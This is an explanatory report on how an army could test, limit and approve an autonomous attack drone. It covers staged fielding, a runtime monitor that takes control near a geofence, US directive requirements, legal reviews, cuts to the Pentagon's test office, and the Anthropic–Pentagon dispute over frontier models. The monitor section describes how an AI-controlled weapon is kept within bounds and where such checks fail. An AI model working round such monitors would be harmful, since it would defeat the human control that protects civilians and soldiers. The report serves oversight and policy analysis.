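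### Fielding the drone for part of its job

An army can approve a drone one task at a time instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. Officials can certify it to fly a route, stay inside a boundary, report vehicles or attack them as the evidence for each task becomes ready. For example, the code that keeps the drone inside its boundary might be ready a year before the software that recognises vehicles.

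Narrow operating limits exclude situations that the tests cover badly. If the army forbids attacks in ploughed fields, it no longer needs 299 flights over them. It still needs a way to enforce the limit that does not depend on the recogniser. A planner can mark the ploughed fields on a recent satellite picture and draw the drone's boundary around them. Programming the drone to avoid brown soil would rely on the same camera and probably a similar network. Limits also make the weapon less useful militarily, since an enemy who learns of this one will park tanks in ploughed fields.

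Gradual fielding widens the limits as evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues' proposal to begin with the least risky function could become a plan like this:

| What the drone may do | Evidence needed before the next step |
|---|---|
| Scout, and mark vehicles on a map | People identify a random sample of the vehicles it marked and of those it ignored |
| Attack once an operator has confirmed the target | A count of the targets operators rejected, and a second crew's check on a sample of those they approved |
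| Attack alone where planners have confirmed that no civilians remain | Film from a second drone showing what each attack hit |
| Attack alone over working farmland | Continued checks, repeated after each update |

When an operator rejects a target, the army learns of a mistake before it hurts anyone. The second crew is there because people who have watched a machine be right 200 times tend to approve the next target without looking.

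Starting with a small number of missions limits the damage if the decision to field the weapon is wrong. If the true failure rate is one in 300, the first 30 unsupervised missions have about a 10 percent chance of including an unintended engagement, while 10,000 missions would include about 33. However, 30 missions without an unintended engagement are very weak evidence that the failure rate is low, so they do not justify a commander launching thousands more.

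### A monitor that can enforce a boundary

Runtime assurance combines a monitor that tracks a safety-relevant quantity, a switching rule that determines when the complex controller must hand over control, and a backup controller that does something simple and safe. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if the pilot is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

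For the drone, the monitor measures the distance to the boundary. The switching rule has to leave room for everything that could happen between the decision to turn and the end of the turn. Engineers might add up the distances like this, for a drone flying at 20 metres a second:

| Allowance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Half a second to react | 10 |
| The turn itself | 30 |
| Drift in an 8-metre-a-second tailwind | 23 |
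| A tenth of a second until the monitor's next check | 3 |
| Error in the satellite position | 5 |
| Variation between flights (three standard deviations) | 12 |
| **Total** | **83** |

When the drone comes within 83 metres of the boundary, the backup controller takes over, locks the warhead and turns the drone steeply towards the middle of the area. It gives back control only when the drone is well inside the boundary, for example 150 metres from it. Without the gap between these two distances, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

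Engineers can check the monitor and the backup thoroughly because both are short. The method's main attraction for a weapon with a black box component is that engineers don't have to assume anything about the neural network. The backup takes over at 83 metres whatever manoeuvre the network commands.

The safety margin, a strip 83 metres wide along each side, takes up 30 percent of a patrol area of one square kilometre. A rule that counted only the drone's speed towards the boundary could recover much of that ground, but engineers would have to verify a more complicated monitor.

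Every row of the table also depends on a measurement that can stop being valid. On the high plateau the drone flies faster and needs more room to turn, so the monitor should calculate the turning distance from the current speed rather than use a stored value of 83. If jamming blocks satellite positioning, the monitor cannot locate the boundary, so designers have to choose a response beforehand, such as locking the warhead and flying home using the drone's internal motion sensors.

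Nobody can write a switching rule for lawful targets, because no instrument on the drone measures what makes a target lawful. Under the law of war, whether the drone may attack a vehicle depends on whether the vehicle is a military objective, whether its crew has surrendered, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A tank whose crew has surrendered by radio, for example, looks the same as one that is about to fire. A switching rule is possible for a boundary because a receiver can measure the distance to it without the recogniser.

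Engineers could give a second recogniser the power to veto attacks. If its mistakes were independent of the first's and it let through one wrong target in ten, it would prevent 90 percent of unintended engagements. But two recognisers can share a mistake, just as separately written programs can, and the veto would then fail in the field where the farmer needed it. A monitor can enforce measurable substitutes for legal judgement, such as blocking attacks within 500 metres of a listed hospital. Such rules reduce the risk, but a person still has to judge whether the remaining targets are lawful.

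### What the American directive requires

United States policy would not forbid the drone. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, like the 2012 version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a common misunderstanding of the 2012 version on this point.

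What the drone would need is the approval of senior officials, twice. Before formal development, the Department of Defense requires the consent of the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. At that point the three officials have to verify, among other things, that:

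- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, with a rigour that matches the consequences of an unintended engagement
- trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off
- a monitoring system will pick up changes in the environment, the data and the way soldiers use the weapon
- engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
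- lawyers have completed a legal review.

Fast reprogramming is hard to reconcile with realistic testing. A contractor who can correct the tractor error overnight by sending new weights can also put an untested recogniser into every drone.

The 2012 directive said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version says that testing and training will "provide sufficient confidence". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls this "a softer requirement"; Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. The new wording is closer to what testers can deliver, since a run of tests without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. But neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 operational test manual sets a pass mark for "sufficient". The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels"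 while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not say what levels are acceptable. Officials could approve the drone at one failure in 300 missions, or reject it at one in 1,000, and comply with the directive either way.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expected this to help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

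In other respects the 2023 text is stricter. The old version required limits on how long an engagement could last, and the new one adds limits on where it can take place. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is hard to achieve with a trained recogniser.

A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Whether the drone needs a new review depends on how officials worded its approval. Approval for "temperate farmland" would cover ploughed fields in October, but approval for "farmland with standing crops" would not, and the drone would need a new review before flying there. Approvals should describe conditions as narrowly as the tests did.

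Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that attack objects rather than people, under an operator's supervision, to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot in its automatic mode fits this exemption, although the Patriot has some of the best-documented accidents of any such system. Scharre points out that the 2023 version of the policy widened the exemption by dropping the requirement that people be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

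Outside experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revision made a vague process usable without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association read it as a "green light to commanders and project managers". The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly officials apply the revision.

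### The order to rewrite it

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while making sure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, doubted that 90 days was enough time for the analysis. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose access to bases in a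 country where an accident happened. This gives an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately, which is a reason to test against manipulation as well as chance failures. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would also prevent friendly fire by semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software.

The rewrite may also change which systems count as autonomous weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software and sensors that leads to an attack, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update. The choice affects testing because a drone that fires only at targets picked by a separate program could escape review if officials look at the drone alone.

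In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require ways to intervene and take manual control, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident investigators have never had such a record of near misses for weapons like the Patriot. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

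### Legal reviews and rules outside the United States

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before the weapon is fielded.

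Lawyers reviewing the drone rely on the testers' results. The law prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and whether the drone is one of them depends on how often and where it mistakes tractors for tanks. A lawyer who sees only the laboratory score might approve the drone for use anywhere, but one who sees the results broken down by soil and season could approve it for only some conditions. Article 36 leaves the review method to each state and does not require states to publish the outcome.

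Britain has joined the protocol. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a Ministry of Defence policy statement, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising in real time or by setting the system's limits in advance, so a soldier who draws the drone's boundary before launch might satisfy the policy. But the drone then chooses among everything inside the boundary, so whether the soldier's involvement is enough depends on how well the recogniser works. Like the American policy, the British one cannot be applied without test evidence.

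The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons to be regulated or banned internationally. Governments have discussed these weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than ten years.

### Who checks the evidence

All of these rules depend on someone competent and independent reading the test results. For major American weapons, that is the job of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its workforce and drop functions that were duplicative or not required by law. In June 2026 GAO published the office's number of authorised civilian posts before and after the cuts.

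| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The land warfare group, which might well oversee an army's attack drone, has recovered least. It has five posts where it had 19.

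The number of programmes the office oversees fell too, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That is still nearly four programmes for each post in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts. The ratio is rough because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop in programmes, so the loss of staff does not explain all of it.

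GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the officers who assess individual weapons said they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of soldiers getting weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The drone's soil problem fits that description. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Some officers worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid certain tests. The officers' colleagues had lost their jobs, which may have affected their views. The GAO summary cites no weapon that reached soldiers with such a shortfall as a result of the changes, but auditors cannot count shortfalls that nobody documents.

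The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads a separate effort, Responsible AI, meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials settle such questions, and how often the forum meets. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, when the department counted 378 uses of AI. The armed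 services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but a staff of three could hardly have looked closely at many of those uses.

The Responsible AI division also has two jobs that can conflict when a test result is itself a barrier to adoption. Officials told GAO that the division was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers.

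### Whether to field sooner

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. According to GAO, it calls for a "wartime footing" and an "AI first" force, and sets new timelines for development. There are serious arguments for this urgency. Soldiers die while a useful weapon is still being tested, and an enemy who fields weapons sooner learns from them sooner. Real use also exposes faults that no test plan includes, as it did within days when drones overheated at Fort Irwin.

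People who want stronger independent testing, including Gallego, reply that a fielded defect kills people too, and that a single weapon design can cause the same mistake thousands of times. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* takes the same side, and in October 2026 it urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the defence bill.

A rough calculation shows that the two sides really disagree about how soon the army would notice a defect. Suppose the drone would save ten soldiers a month and proper testing would take another six months, so that waiting would lead to 60 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a defect that kills one civilian in 5 percent of missions, and that the extra testing would certainly find it. Fielding the drone now would then kill an average of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 civilians per mission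 until someone noticed the defect. Counting every life equally, the expected deaths from fielding now would equal those from waiting after 6,000 missions. The army should therefore field the drone at once if it would notice the defect within 100 missions, but wait if it would still not have noticed after 10,000.

Whether fielding is the fastest way to find defects depends on the kind of defect. Soldiers notice an overheating drone the same afternoon, but they may never notice that a drone has mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles, because its log would list them as armoured vehicles. An army that wants to move fast therefore has a greater need than a cautious one for second drones to film each strike, a repository of near misses, and staff to review both. Cutting the test office while speeding up fielding removes some of the people who would make the faster pace defensible.

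The sharpest public dispute has been about a different kind of AI, frontier models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Congressional Research Service quotes him in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* and adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

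The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should set the limits. In January the Secretary of Defense had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, the department took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

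The two sides were largely answering different questions. Amodei's claim was about reliability, which testers could in principle check for a particular model in a particular weapon. The Pentagon's claim was about who has the authority to decide, and a government can be right about that and still field a weapon that doesn't work. Amodei's statement is also of little use to an army judging the example drone, whose recogniser is a small network trained for one task.

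NSPM-11 has since settled part of the question of authority. According to The Next Web, it bars AI companies from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on their own, even if they have safety concerns. A sound reason for the rule is that no army wants a supplier to switch off its equipment during a battle. But the maker is often the first to learn of a latent defect, as the manufacturer of the Lohatlha gun was. Under this rule, a company that finds one in a fielded model has to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it.
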